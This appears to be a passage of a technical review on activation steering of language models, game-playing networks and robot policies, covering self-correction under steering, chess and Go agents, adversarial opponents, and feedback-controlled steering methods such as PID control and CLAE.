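In one example, steering towards body positions led the model to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation, which scored 75 instead of 0. The new explanation still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

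Nobody knows why only Llama-3.3-70B recovered this often. It was the largest model in the study, but McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also applied the edit 41% of the way through this network, compared with 48% to 62% in the others, so more layers came after it. They preferred this layer partly because it produced clearer self-corrections. The measure may also miss recovery in the smaller models, because it excludes answers that drift back to the topic without an explicit restart.

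Restarts were most common when the steering strength was slightly below the calibrated value, while much stronger edits produced repetitive text. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE features gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers built the vector.

Twenty-six features activated differently when an answer matched its question than when it belonged to another question. Setting these features to zero reduced the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce it. On 20 new questions the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers per condition, the difference is only three answers.

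Encouraging models to correct themselves produced more attempts but didn't make those attempts more successful. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and about half of the restarts still helped. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The researchers tried only one training recipe and didn't steer the model during training, so training with the edit active might work better.

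### The same off-topic opening without the edit

To test whether the restart is a reaction to the altered activations or to the text already written, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic openings of steered answers as the start of its own answer.

| Condition | Answers that start again | Restarts that improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, first 500 characters given | 7.0% | about 95% |
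| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters given | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters given | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters given | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this test included only answers with long off-topic openings, which excluded those where the model corrected itself early.

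The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the change to its activations. Keeping the edit on makes restarts rarer and less successful. Multiplying the two columns gives a successful recovery in about 7% to 13% of unsteered answers and 1% to 1.5% of steered ones. Most unsteered answers still contained no explicit restart, so a visible mistake doesn't guarantee a correction.

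This control resembles a release test, because the edit influences the opening and is absent afterwards. A language model normally stores activations from earlier words and reads them again for each new one, so an ordinary release would leave the edited activations in place. Here the model recomputes the opening's activations without the edit, so only the words carry over.

The researchers also tested how the model stays on topic after a restart while the edit is still active. They scored continuations for relevance from 0 to 100. Steered text scored 8.7 with no opening and 30.4 after a clean on-topic opening, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words therefore account for roughly half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may account for the rest.

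Selection may also explain part of the difference. A case counts as resistance only if it ends with a better attempt, so the third group contains only successful restarts, while the other groups include continuations that went badly.

### How far does writing resemble acting?

In both text generation and robot control, an early mistake changes the later inputs, and a held edit biases the response to that mistake. But mistakes are easier to correct in text, because a language model can read every word it has written, while a robot's camera may not show what the robot did a minute ago. The question also stays in the language model's context, so the model can compare its answer with it.

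The 95% success rate after a restart is weak evidence of how often a robot would recover once an edit stops. A wrong paragraph does little harm if a good one follows, especially since the study's measure compares the last attempt with the first, but a robot can't undo a coffee spill by announcing a restart. Human writing also probably contains many examples of people correcting themselves, whereas clean robot demonstrations don't show any recoveries.

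The difference between keeping an edit on and turning it off may carry over. A policy that can respond usefully to its mistake may still fail to do so while the edit is on.

### Switching an edit off during a rollout

Some agent experiments come close to testing whether a trained policy steers itself back. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent usually replanned after an edit stopped. When Grant and colleagues removed features from GR00T N1.5 only early in a rollout, the harm lasted, but the success rates don't show whether the robot had started to return to its path.

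*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* used the opposite order, with operators switching an edit on after the robot had committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. The robot then recovered in 59.3% of cases, but the edit supplied the correction by making the model reason before it acted. The "temporal localization" test in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* compares edits at early and late layers rather than at different times in a rollout.

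One part of RoboRecover is closer to a release test. Li and colleagues added random numbers to the hand's movement commands for the first 150 steps and then stopped. However, they changed commands instead of activations, and they discarded cases in which the policy got back on course by itself, which a release test has to count.

We know of no study that adds a steering vector to a game or robot agent, removes it partway through and follows the path afterwards. Such a test could apply the vector for 50 steps and then continue from the same state in four ways:

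| What controls the agent after step 50 | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The edited policy | The lasting effect of a held edit |
| The unedited policy, with its memory intact | Recovery after release |
| The unedited policy, with its memory recomputed without the edit | How much of the remaining effect comes from memory |
| The commands recorded in an unedited run | Whether the deviation fades without any correction by the policy |

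The researcher would repeat this with a random vector and with three policies that share an architecture and a task, one trained by reinforcement learning, one on clean demonstrations and one on noisy demonstrations. The researcher should set the steering strength separately for each policy so that all three are equally far off course when the edit stops. Otherwise, a policy whose later layers cancel most of the edit would seem to have corrected itself across steps. If 86% of rollouts recover in one condition and 70% in another, about 100 rollouts per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

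If the ability to recover comes from training, the policies trained by reinforcement learning or on noisy demonstrations should recover more often after release than the one trained on clean demonstrations. If all three recover equally well, and replaying the recorded commands also brings the agent back, the environment is causing the recovery.

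## What happens when an opponent responds to the edited agent?

In a two-player game, unlike in a maze or a robot's tabletop task, an opponent chooses every other move and gains from the agent's mistakes. A strong opponent picks the reply that best exploits a mistake, so a deviation the agent would recover from in a maze can decide the game.

The opponent's policy is part of the environment's factor p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) in the formula for the probability of a trajectory. As long as the opponent follows the same policy in every game, the bounds from imitation-learning theory still hold. But each opponent makes a different environment, so an edit that does little harm against one may do serious harm against another.

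### One weak move against three opponents

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can always win by answering each of the opponent's moves with enough counters to make the two moves total four.

The agent moves first and should take two, leaving eight. Suppose an edit applied only during this move makes it take one instead. On later moves, the agent leaves a multiple of four whenever it can and otherwise takes one.

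| Opponent | Unedited agent wins | Agent wins after one edited move |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | 100% | 100% |
| Takes a random number | 100% | 96.3% |
| Plays perfectly | 100% | 0% |

The edit has the same single-step effect in every row. To exploit the agent's mistake, the random opponent has to choose the right number three times in a row, which happens in one game out of 27. With 22 counters, it would need six correct replies, which happens in one game out of 729. A longer game therefore gives the agent more chances to recover against the random opponent, but none against the perfect one.

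If the edit stays on and gives each of the agent's three decisions a 10% chance of being wrong, the perfect opponent wins 27.1% of games. This is close to the limit of Tε, or 30%, because the opponent wins after any wrong choice.

Some weak moves do less harm. A chess player who is a queen ahead can usually make one and still win, and a weak move in an already lost position makes little difference. An edit could even help if it leads to positions that a particular opponent handles badly.

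### When does one move matter?

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the effect of changing a single move in chess. The chess program Stockfish played against itself at a reduced strength of 1500 Elo. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91%. At chosen moments, full-strength Stockfish replaced one or more of White's moves. Each score below is an average over a million games, with a draw counting as half a win.

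| Moves replaced | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One, at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 |
| One, when the position would improve enough at once | 0.656 |
| One, chosen for its predicted effect on the final result | 0.705 |
| Two, chosen for their predicted effect on the final result | 0.822 |

Improving one well-timed move helped more than improving five random ones. The most successful rule compares two futures that differ in one move, with weak play afterwards in both. The mixed policies in the proof of uTε use the same comparison. Keren improved moves instead of spoiling them, so the results don't measure the damage from a bad edit. They do suggest that an edit that changes one move per game could have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the move.

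The value of a move also depends on who has to play the rest of the game. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), 20 people played 600 games under three conditions. Players rated below 2000 won more often with advice from the Valuemax method than with advice from Stockfish. Stockfish's moves may often work only when followed by precise moves that these players couldn't find.

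### A steering vector for chess skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, steered networks through whole games. He trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on the written records of 16 million human games. The models predict the next character of the record, so they choose moves without search. Simple probes on the activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with about 90% accuracy.

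Karvonen's skill vector is the difference in average activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. He added it to or subtracted it from the biases of several layers, so that it acted on every character of the game.

The opponent was Stockfish 16 at level 0, its lowest setting, rated roughly 1300. At reduced strength, Stockfish is programmed to play some inferior moves, so this opponent falls between the random and the perfect player in the counter game. Karvonen ran 5,000 games per condition. In half of the conditions, games began from the normal starting position, and in the other half they began after 20 random moves. Draws again count as half a win.

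| Network and start | Vector subtracted | Unedited | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 5.5% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 16 layers, random start | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers, random start | 3.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

These win rates are trajectory effects because they depend on every move by both players. The change in single moves may be much smaller. Suppose the network makes 40 moves per game and wins unless one of them is a decisive mistake. A win rate of 69.6% then corresponds to a 0.9% chance of such a mistake per move, and 11.9% corresponds to 5.2%. This calculation is crude because an opponent at this level misses many opportunities, but it illustrates how raising the chance of a decisive mistake by about four percentage points per move could make a network that usually wins lose most of its games.

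A different change had a similarly large effect on Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) reports that Maia-2's win rate against a copy of itself that always played the most probable move fell from 50% to 5% when it chose moves at random with a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable moves more likely.

Almost any damage to a network would lower its win rate, so the increases are better evidence that Karvonen's vector is related to skill. From the normal start, the larger network's gain is small. It is about three times the standard error, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which probably inflates the gain a little. The opponent's settings matter as much as the edit. The same unedited network won only 64% of games in an earlier test that limited Stockfish's search by time instead of by the number of positions.

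Some of the losses with the vector subtracted may come from illegal moves. Karvonen kept at least 98% of moves legal, but at 98%, a 40-move game would have a 55% chance of containing at least one illegal attempt.

### Why did the vector help most after random moves?

The networks learned to predict the next move in a game record, whether the players were good or bad. After 20 random moves, the record looks like a game between very weak players, so a good prediction is another weak move. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the vector may therefore have restored an ability the network wasn't using. There was less to restore in games from the normal starting position, because the players in the training data were, on average, stronger than the network.

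If this explanation is right, these networks have a feedback loop that the maze agent lacks. A bad move stays in the record and makes the player look weaker, so the network may play worse from then on. An edit that causes a few early mistakes could therefore make the network play worse long after a researcher switches it off, even if the position is still equal. Nobody has tested this with the skill vector.

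The choice of opponent can also hide an edit's effect. The Elo formula converts a rating advantage of d points into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). By this formula, in games from the normal start, subtracting the vector lowered the 16-layer network's rating by about 490 points, and adding it raised the rating by 23. Against an opponent rated 800 points above Stockfish level 0, the formula predicts scores of 0.1% with the vector subtracted, 2.2% without an edit and 2.5% with the vector added, so the 490-point loss would appear as a drop of about two percentage points. An opponent weak enough to lose to every version of the network would also hide the loss.

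### Edits tested on single positions

Most other edits to game-playing networks have been judged only by the next move. The best-known examples are edits to Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) changed the network's activations to represent a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that adding simple vectors is enough to change these marks.

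Later studies refine the method but keep the same kind of test. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) flips or empties one occupied square in the network's representation and compares the next-move predictions with those for the intended board. *MetaOthello* (2026) converts a network's activations from its encoding of one set of rules to its encoding of another. The conversion worked throughout the game at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth and last layer, it worked well for the first prediction but less well as the game went on, because no layers remained to recompute the move.

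These experiments provide good evidence that the networks use an internal board to choose moves, but they don't show how well an edited network would play. Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal, a task that doesn't reward winning.

Karvonen made a similar edit to his 16-layer chess network, removing a piece from its internal board and from a copy of the real board. With the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the copy, compared with 40.5% without it. On the real board, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the network moved other pieces onto the square that the removed piece still occupied. If that rate applied to every move, only 21% of games would get through ten moves without an illegal attempt. The edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, which a strong opponent could exploit even when every move is legal.

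Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger program, combines a network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network without the search. The researchers ran it on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the square where a piece would land two moves later in the solution often made the correct first move much less likely. The network therefore uses information about future moves when it chooses its current move. This result does not show whether such an edit would lose a game, or against which opponents.

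*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) steered Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as input and imitates that player's mistakes, by amplifying SAE features related to chess concepts such as threats. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random steering raised it to 16.3%. The test used only positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. The edit may do much less in ordinary positions, or introduce new mistakes there, so the gain can't be converted into a win rate.

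### Better at some puzzles and worse at chess

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela's network seems to solve in an intermediate layer but then gets wrong. The intermediate layer favours the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output favours a safer one. The researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of these "forgotten" puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

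Many of these puzzles take several moves, but the opponent's replies come from the recorded solution, so the opponent is fixed, in the terms of the counter game. Each puzzle position also has one clearly winning move, which is often bold. Less caution could therefore help on the puzzles but hurt in ordinary games, and the researchers didn't play any games with the steering vector.

They did play games with another edit, which sets the output of all later layers to zero to show which move an earlier layer favours. With only the last layer zeroed, the network found the first move in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, against none without the edit, but it failed 23.3% of the puzzles the unedited network had solved. In a tournament of whole games, its rating was 1670, compared with 2268 for the complete network, which implies an expected score of about 3% against the complete network.

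So an edit that looks like a clear improvement on one set of positions can make the agent lose nearly every game. The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles because the cautious play produced by the last layer is a mistake there, but that caution apparently helps a great deal in the positions that come up in games.

### Can search reject an edited move?

When Leela plays as a complete program, its network outputs a policy and a value, an estimate of who will win. A search tries out sequences of moves, starting with those the policy favours, and uses the value to evaluate the positions it reaches. Leela then plays the move the search visited most often. If an edit changes only the policy, the search can still reveal that the favoured move is bad.

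Sandmann and colleagues tested this case to see how forgotten puzzles affect the complete program in normal use. They silenced the last layer for the policy but not for the value. The number of nodes is roughly the number of positions the search may examine, and with one node Leela plays the policy's first choice.

| Nodes | Previously solved puzzles, edited policy | Forgotten puzzles, unedited policy | Forgotten puzzles, edited policy |
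|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Searching eight nodes was enough to repair most of the damage on previously solved puzzles. Search also removes most of the edit's benefit, because with 2,048 nodes the unedited program solves the forgotten puzzles almost as often as the edited one. Puzzles favour a veto because one move is far better than the rest. In a quiet position, a long search may still choose a slightly inferior move.

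A steering vector would usually change the value as well, since Leela's two outputs share all the layers before them. We know of no experiment that steers both outputs and then lets the program search, so we can only reason about the consequences. Suppose a quiet move leads to a position with a true winning chance of 60%, and a sacrifice leads to one with 40%. If an edit adds 30 points to the network's estimate for every position after the sacrifice, the sacrifice appears to have a 70% chance of winning. The search then favors the sacrifice, and examining more positions doesn't help, because the edit inflates their values too. The search gets values that the edit can't change only when it reaches checkmate or another end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

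The edited network also has to predict the opponent's replies. If the edit makes it overlook a kind of attack, the search will rarely try that attack as a reply, and the agent may play a move that allows it. An error that raises or lowers the value of every position by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking of the agent's moves stays the same.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the value matters. With the settings from Leela's training, the search failed to settle on the solution in 49 of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the value wrongly rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search spent little time on it. Nobody had edited the value in those cases, but an edit that caused the same error should have the same result.

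### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

Stockfish plays good chess against everyone, but a more dangerous opponent could study one agent and steer the game towards positions it handles badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers trained an adversary that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The adversary could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

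KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), newly trained adversaries still found working versions of the attack. One won 65% of games against a defended version of KataGo from December 2023, which searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move. Human players can handle these positions easily.

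Nobody edited KataGo's activations in these games, so we can't use them to tell whether an edit creates weaknesses of this kind or makes existing ones easier to find. They do show that a very strong agent can fail badly in states that ordinary opponents may almost never lead it into, and that even a great deal of search may not save it. An edited agent could therefore have a high win rate against Stockfish and still lose often to an opponent trained to beat it. Since unedited agents have such weaknesses too, a fair test would train one adversary against each version, with the same amount of computation.

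The bounds from imitation-learning theory don't cover this situation, because they compare two policies in the same environment. An edit might change one move in a thousand in games against ordinary opponents, which limits the change in results to 4% over 40 moves. An adversary that learns about the edit can steer the game toward the rare positions where the edit always changes the move.

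## Can an edit that adjusts itself at each step keep the agent on course?

A constant steering vector keeps pushing after the agent has gone as far as the researcher wanted. Feedback-controlled steering can ease off, because it responds to a measurement such as the height of the robot's hand. In the scalar model xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b, a constant push changes only b. If the edit instead counteracts the current deviation with strength K, the model becomes

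xₜ₊₁ = (a − K)·xₜ + b,

where b is whatever push remains from other causes. Feedback therefore changes the multiplier. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.01, the deviation grows without limit. Adding feedback with K = 0.3 lowers the multiplier to 0.8, and the deviation levels off at 0.05. The same equation applies to an edit that should move the agent somewhere new, if x is the distance from the new place.

Too much feedback can make the error grow. In this example, a K above 2.1 makes the multiplier smaller than −1, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. Old measurements lower this limit. If a = 1, K can be almost 2 when the measurement is current, but it must stay below 1 when the measurement is one step old and below about 0.35 when it is four steps old. Long chunks of commands cause similar delays.

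The edit also has to work in a known direction. If a stronger edit lowers the hand in some states instead of raising it, the multiplier in those states is a + K, and the controller makes the error worse.

Even a well-tuned controller can't undo an absorbing event. It can only make the event less likely, and only if the quantity it measures changes early enough for it to respond. A camera may show a glass slipping out of the robot's fingers, but a controller that measures only the height of the hand will detect no change until the glass has gone. A controller can also meet its target while the agent fails at the task, for example by holding the hand at exactly the target height while the fingers close beside the cup.

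### The three terms of PID control

Engineers often use a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Babu and colleagues use one to set the steering strength in a method they call CTRL-STEER:

αₜ = K_P·eₜ + K_I·(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D·(eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

The error eₜ is the target minus the measured value, and the three constants K are the gains. To see what each term does, suppose an edit should hold a robot's hand 10 cm above its usual path. At each step, each unit of α lifts the hand by 1 cm, and the policy removes 20% of the extra height.

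The *proportional* term pushes harder when the current error is larger. With K_P = 0.3, the hand settles at 6 cm, where the lift of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 cm equals the 1.2 cm that the policy takes away. A larger K_P narrows the gap, but above 1.8 the hand swings up and down by growing amounts, and even at that limit the balance point is only 9 cm.

The *integral* term adds up all the errors so far, so the push grows for as long as the hand is too low. With K_I = 0.05 as well, the hand reaches 9.2 cm after ten steps and 9.8 cm after 20, and eventually settles at 10 cm. But the sum also grows when the hand can't move, a problem engineers call *windup*. If something holds the hand at 6 cm for 50 steps, the errors add up to 200, and the hand shoots up to almost 23 cm when it comes free.

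The *derivative* term responds to changes in the error. If the hand is rising by 2 cm per step, the error shrinks by the same amount, and K_D = 0.5 reduces the lift by 1 cm. This can prevent overshooting, but it also amplifies noise. If each height reading can be off by 0.5 cm in either direction, the error can seem to change by 1 cm while the hand is still. Babu and colleagues kept their gains low partly for this reason.

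### Did the controllers on OpenVLA steer the robot?

Babu and colleagues applied the PID controller to the same ten neurons that they had set to fixed values. The controller gives all ten the same value, between 0 and 20, and recomputes it at every step. The target for height was twice the hand's starting height, and the target for speed was 30 cm/s. The unedited robot never reached either target.

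They also trained a second network to choose a separate value for each neuron. Its reward in training was the hand's height or speed plus a large bonus for completing the task. During a rollout, the network receives the ten neurons' activations, the latest changes in them, its own previous output and the share of the episode that has passed, but not the hand's height or speed.

The robot could still do its tasks with either controller. The unedited OpenVLA succeeded in 71.4% of rollouts. With PID control, the rate was 71% for height steering and 72.5% for speed steering. With the learned controller, it was 73.9% and 76.1%, respectively. A fixed value of 20 had made most rollouts fail.

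Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback improves the trade-off between steering and task success. But their own measurements show hardly any steering on these tasks:

| LIBERO task group | Height, unedited | Height, PID | Height, learned | Speed, unedited | Speed, PID | Speed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 83.2 cm | 82.8 cm | 80.4 cm | 11.3 cm/s | 10.9 cm/s | 11.0 cm/s |
| Goal | 105.6 cm | 105.8 cm | 106.2 cm | 14.0 cm/s | 13.9 cm/s | 14.0 cm/s |
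| Object | 21.2 cm | 21.0 cm | 21.1 cm | 14.2 cm/s | 14.7 cm/s | 14.1 cm/s |
| Spatial | 106.8 cm | 106.8 cm | 107.2 cm | 17.5 cm/s | 17.6 cm/s | 17.6 cm/s |

The largest increase in height was 0.6 cm, and the largest increase in speed was 0.5 cm/s. In several groups, the steered hand was no higher or no faster than the unedited one. These averages seem to leave out failed rollouts, and they include the time the hand spends grasping. Even so, the simplest explanation for much of the preserved success is that the controllers steered very little. A fixed value of 5 preserved success about as well without any feedback, and its average height and speed were slightly above the unedited values in three of the four groups.

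The published gains fit this explanation. The unedited hand moves at about 14 cm/s, so the speed error is about 16 cm/s. If the formula uses centimetres per second, the proportional term with K_P = 4 would be 64, and the controller would stay at its maximum of 20. It can't have done that, because a fixed value of 20 made almost every rollout fail. If the formula uses metres per second, the proportional term is 0.64. Summing the last 20 errors, which may be what the paper's "control horizon" of 20 steps refers to, would add 1.6 with K_I = 0.5. The total of about 2.2 is less than half the fixed value that was nearly harmless. A plot of the values the controller applied during rollouts would show whether this explanation is correct.

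The learned controller's higher success rate should also be interpreted cautiously. With 800 rollouts per condition, the gain of 4.8 percentage points in the speed test is slightly more than two standard errors, while the gain of 2.5 points in the height test could be due to chance. Because the training reward included task success, the controller may have learned to help with the task instead of speeding up the hand. Training another controller on task success alone would show how much of the gain depends on speed.

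The learned controller started from the PID controller's output. According to the paper's text, success fell from 75% to 65% without this starting point. The detailed results average 76.1% with it and 71.0% without it, so its effect may be smaller than the text's figures suggest.

The BridgeData V2 tasks provide better evidence of steering. The PID controller raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, and the learned controller raised it to 21.4 cm/s. The success rate also rose, from 40% to 45.8% with the PID controller and 48.9% with the learned one. With the fixed value of 20, the hand moved faster than with either controller, but most rollouts failed. The published comparison includes no weaker fixed edit for these tasks, and a value of 5 or 10 might have done as well as the controllers.

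With X-VLA, the learned controller raised the score from 162 to 400 on the measure that adds up height above a threshold, and success stayed at about 60%. But the hand's average height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 m, as did its 95th-percentile height, from 1.140 to 1.123 m. Longer rollouts could explain this combination without any upward steering.

Under a strong fixed edit, the robot had lifted a mug too high and hit the top of the microwave. The learned controller weakened the edit as the robot put the mug in, and the task succeeded. Feedback should help here because the extra height is useful on the way to the microwave but harmful at the door. However, one example can't show how often the controller makes this adjustment when it is needed.

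### Quadrotors that track a speed or keep a formation

Das and colleagues provide stronger evidence that feedback can steer a policy far from its usual behaviour without ruining it. They tested their method, Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing (CLAE), on eight simulated quadrotors that fly to assigned goals in a 10-metre room with obstacles. All eight use the same policy, and each acts on its own observations.

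The edit acts on a layer of only 30 activations, where the policy first combines information about the robot, its neighbours and the obstacles. The researchers select the SAE features that correlate most consistently with the behaviour they want to change. At every step, a small steering network sets a multiplier m between 0.5 and 10 and an offset c between −0.1 and 0.1 for each selected feature. They train this network with reinforcement learning on whole rollouts and leave the original policy and the SAE unchanged.

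In the first task, each quadrotor has to match a changing velocity, and the steering network receives the difference between the actual and desired velocities. In the second, two groups of four quadrotors have to keep a square formation with sides of 0.5 m, and the network receives the positions and velocities of each robot's teammates. In both tasks, the network has information about the quantity it has to help control, which the learned controller on OpenVLA lacked.

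The table shows averages over 1,000 room layouts. The velocity error is in metres per second. A formation error of 0.1 means the distances within a group differ from those of the target square by 10% on average. "Safe arrivals" is the share of robots that reached their goals without colliding.

| Edit | Velocity error | Episodes without collisions | Safe arrivals | Formation error | Episodes without collisions | Safe arrivals |
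|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 88.8% | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fixed push along one feature | 0.305 | 99.0% | 88.2% | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0% |
| Readout edit | 0.294 | 99.0% | 83.6% | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned multipliers only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 86.1% | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Learned offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 85.7% | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Both (CLAE) | 0.085 | 98.7% | 89.9% | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

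With CLAE, the velocity error fell by almost three quarters and the formation error by more than two thirds, with almost no increase in collisions. The unedited policy never receives the desired velocity or formation, so its errors mainly reflect how it flies by default, and comparing the edits with each other is more informative.

The fixed push was nearly harmless in the velocity task, but with it no robot arrived safely in the formation task. A fixed push can't track a velocity that keeps changing. It is even less suitable for a formation, because it shifts every robot's activations by the same amount, while two robots that are too far apart have to move in opposite directions to close the gap.

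Reacting to the current activations wasn't enough either. Das and colleagues adapted the readout edit from Buurmeijer and colleagues' work on robot arms. It calculates its correction from the activations but doesn't learn from the result of the flight. It improved velocity tracking a little but made the formation worse, perhaps partly because Das and colleagues had to adapt a single-robot method to a team.

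The separate tests of multipliers and offsets show why a single measure of steering can be misleading. Offsets alone achieved most of the reduction in both errors, but collisions occurred in about one in five episodes of the velocity task and almost one in four of the formation task. Multipliers alone kept the robots safe but barely steered them. Combining the two solved both problems, though the experiment doesn't show why. The multipliers may restore reactions to obstacles that the offsets weaken.

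Das and colleagues write that "small, bounded affine edits at each policy step can compound" into a large change in behaviour. This is plausible because a quadrotor keeps some of the speed and all of the distance it gains from each push. But they didn't measure the single-step effect of their edits, so we can't tell how much of the change came from compounding. A multiplier of 10 can also be a large edit if the feature is already active.

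Limiting each edit doesn't guarantee that its consequences will be limited. In another test on the formation task, Das and colleagues kept the same limits and changed only the probability distribution from which the steering network draws its edits during training. Every episode then had a collision, and the formation error rose to 3.276. When they let the network edit all 30 activations directly, without the SAE, the error was 0.797 and only 12.7% of robots arrived safely.

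Training the original policy further on the formation task reduced its formation error to 0.199, but safe arrivals also fell, to 89.0%. The steering network did better on both measures with the same amount of training. On real hardware, four small quadrotors ran the complete system on board, 100 times per second, and stayed close together where the unedited policy split them up around an obstacle. The paper shows example flights but gives no count of successes.

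### Choosing when and where to edit

A person can also provide the feedback. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), an early example, identifies units in a trained policy whose activity tracks aspects of movement, such as speed or turning. A person watches the simulated car or legged robot and activates these units when a particular behaviour is needed.

More recent methods learn from successful and failed rollouts what to edit. The COAST filter of Miao and colleagues doesn't change as the rollout goes on, so it isn't a feedback controller. Its effect still depends on the situation, because it multiplies the current activations instead of adding a constant. To build it, the researchers measure how much the activations vary along each direction in the successful rollouts. They convert each variance into a number between 0 and 1,

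s = variance / (variance + constant),

so that directions with a lot of variation get values near 1. The failed rollouts give a second number, f. If both sets of rollouts have the same main directions, the complete filter multiplies each one by

1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1).

| Variation in successes (s) | Variation in failures (f) | Complete filter | Filter with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
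| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The filter preserves almost unchanged only those directions that vary in successes and hardly vary in failures. Miao and colleagues report that these make up about 1% of the dimensions, so the filter weakens nearly everything else. One version uses a different filter at each step where the model refines its noise into a movement. The edit therefore changes while the model computes a single chunk of commands, and the same series of filters repeats for the next one.

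On ten long LIBERO tasks, this version raised the success rate of π0.5 from 43% to 80%, while a fixed steering vector raised it by only 4 percentage points. The researchers had stopped π0.5's training early because the fully trained model fails too rarely on these tasks to provide examples of failure. Their results with a fully trained GR00T N1.5 on seven kitchen tasks are therefore a better guide to ordinary use. On those tasks, a single filter for all refinement steps raised the success rate from 59% to 75%.

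The researchers also report that a filter from one task can help with another if the two tasks have similar failures. The table of these results can't be correct as labelled, because it lists a gain of 67 percentage points from another task's filter on a task that the unedited policy already completed 80% of the time.

*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) times its edits according to the course of the rollout. It uses 24 rollouts per task, labelled as successes or failures, to select one SAE feature whose activation rises and falls differently in the two groups. The method takes three activations at a time and records only their order. For example, the values 2, 5 and 3 form the pattern "lowest, highest, middle", one of six possible patterns. The frequencies of these patterns and a few other statistics give 18 numbers that describe the feature's history.

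During a new rollout, the method compares these numbers with those from the 24 earlier ones and edits the feature only if two conditions hold:

- The history is long enough, and similar enough to the earlier ones, for a meaningful comparison.
- It is closer to the failures than to the successes.

The method then calculates the effect of a range of positive and negative strengths and applies the one that should bring the feature's history closest to the successful ones. Each condition has to hold for several steps in a row before editing starts, so the edit doesn't switch on and off too quickly.

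Zhou and colleagues tested the method on π0.5 and on Fast-WAM, one of a family of robot models called world-action models. They also tested a version of COAST that builds its filter from only the successful rollouts.

| Tasks and model | Unedited | COAST, successes only | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine gripper tasks, π0.5 | 69.0% | 68.4% | 77.7% |
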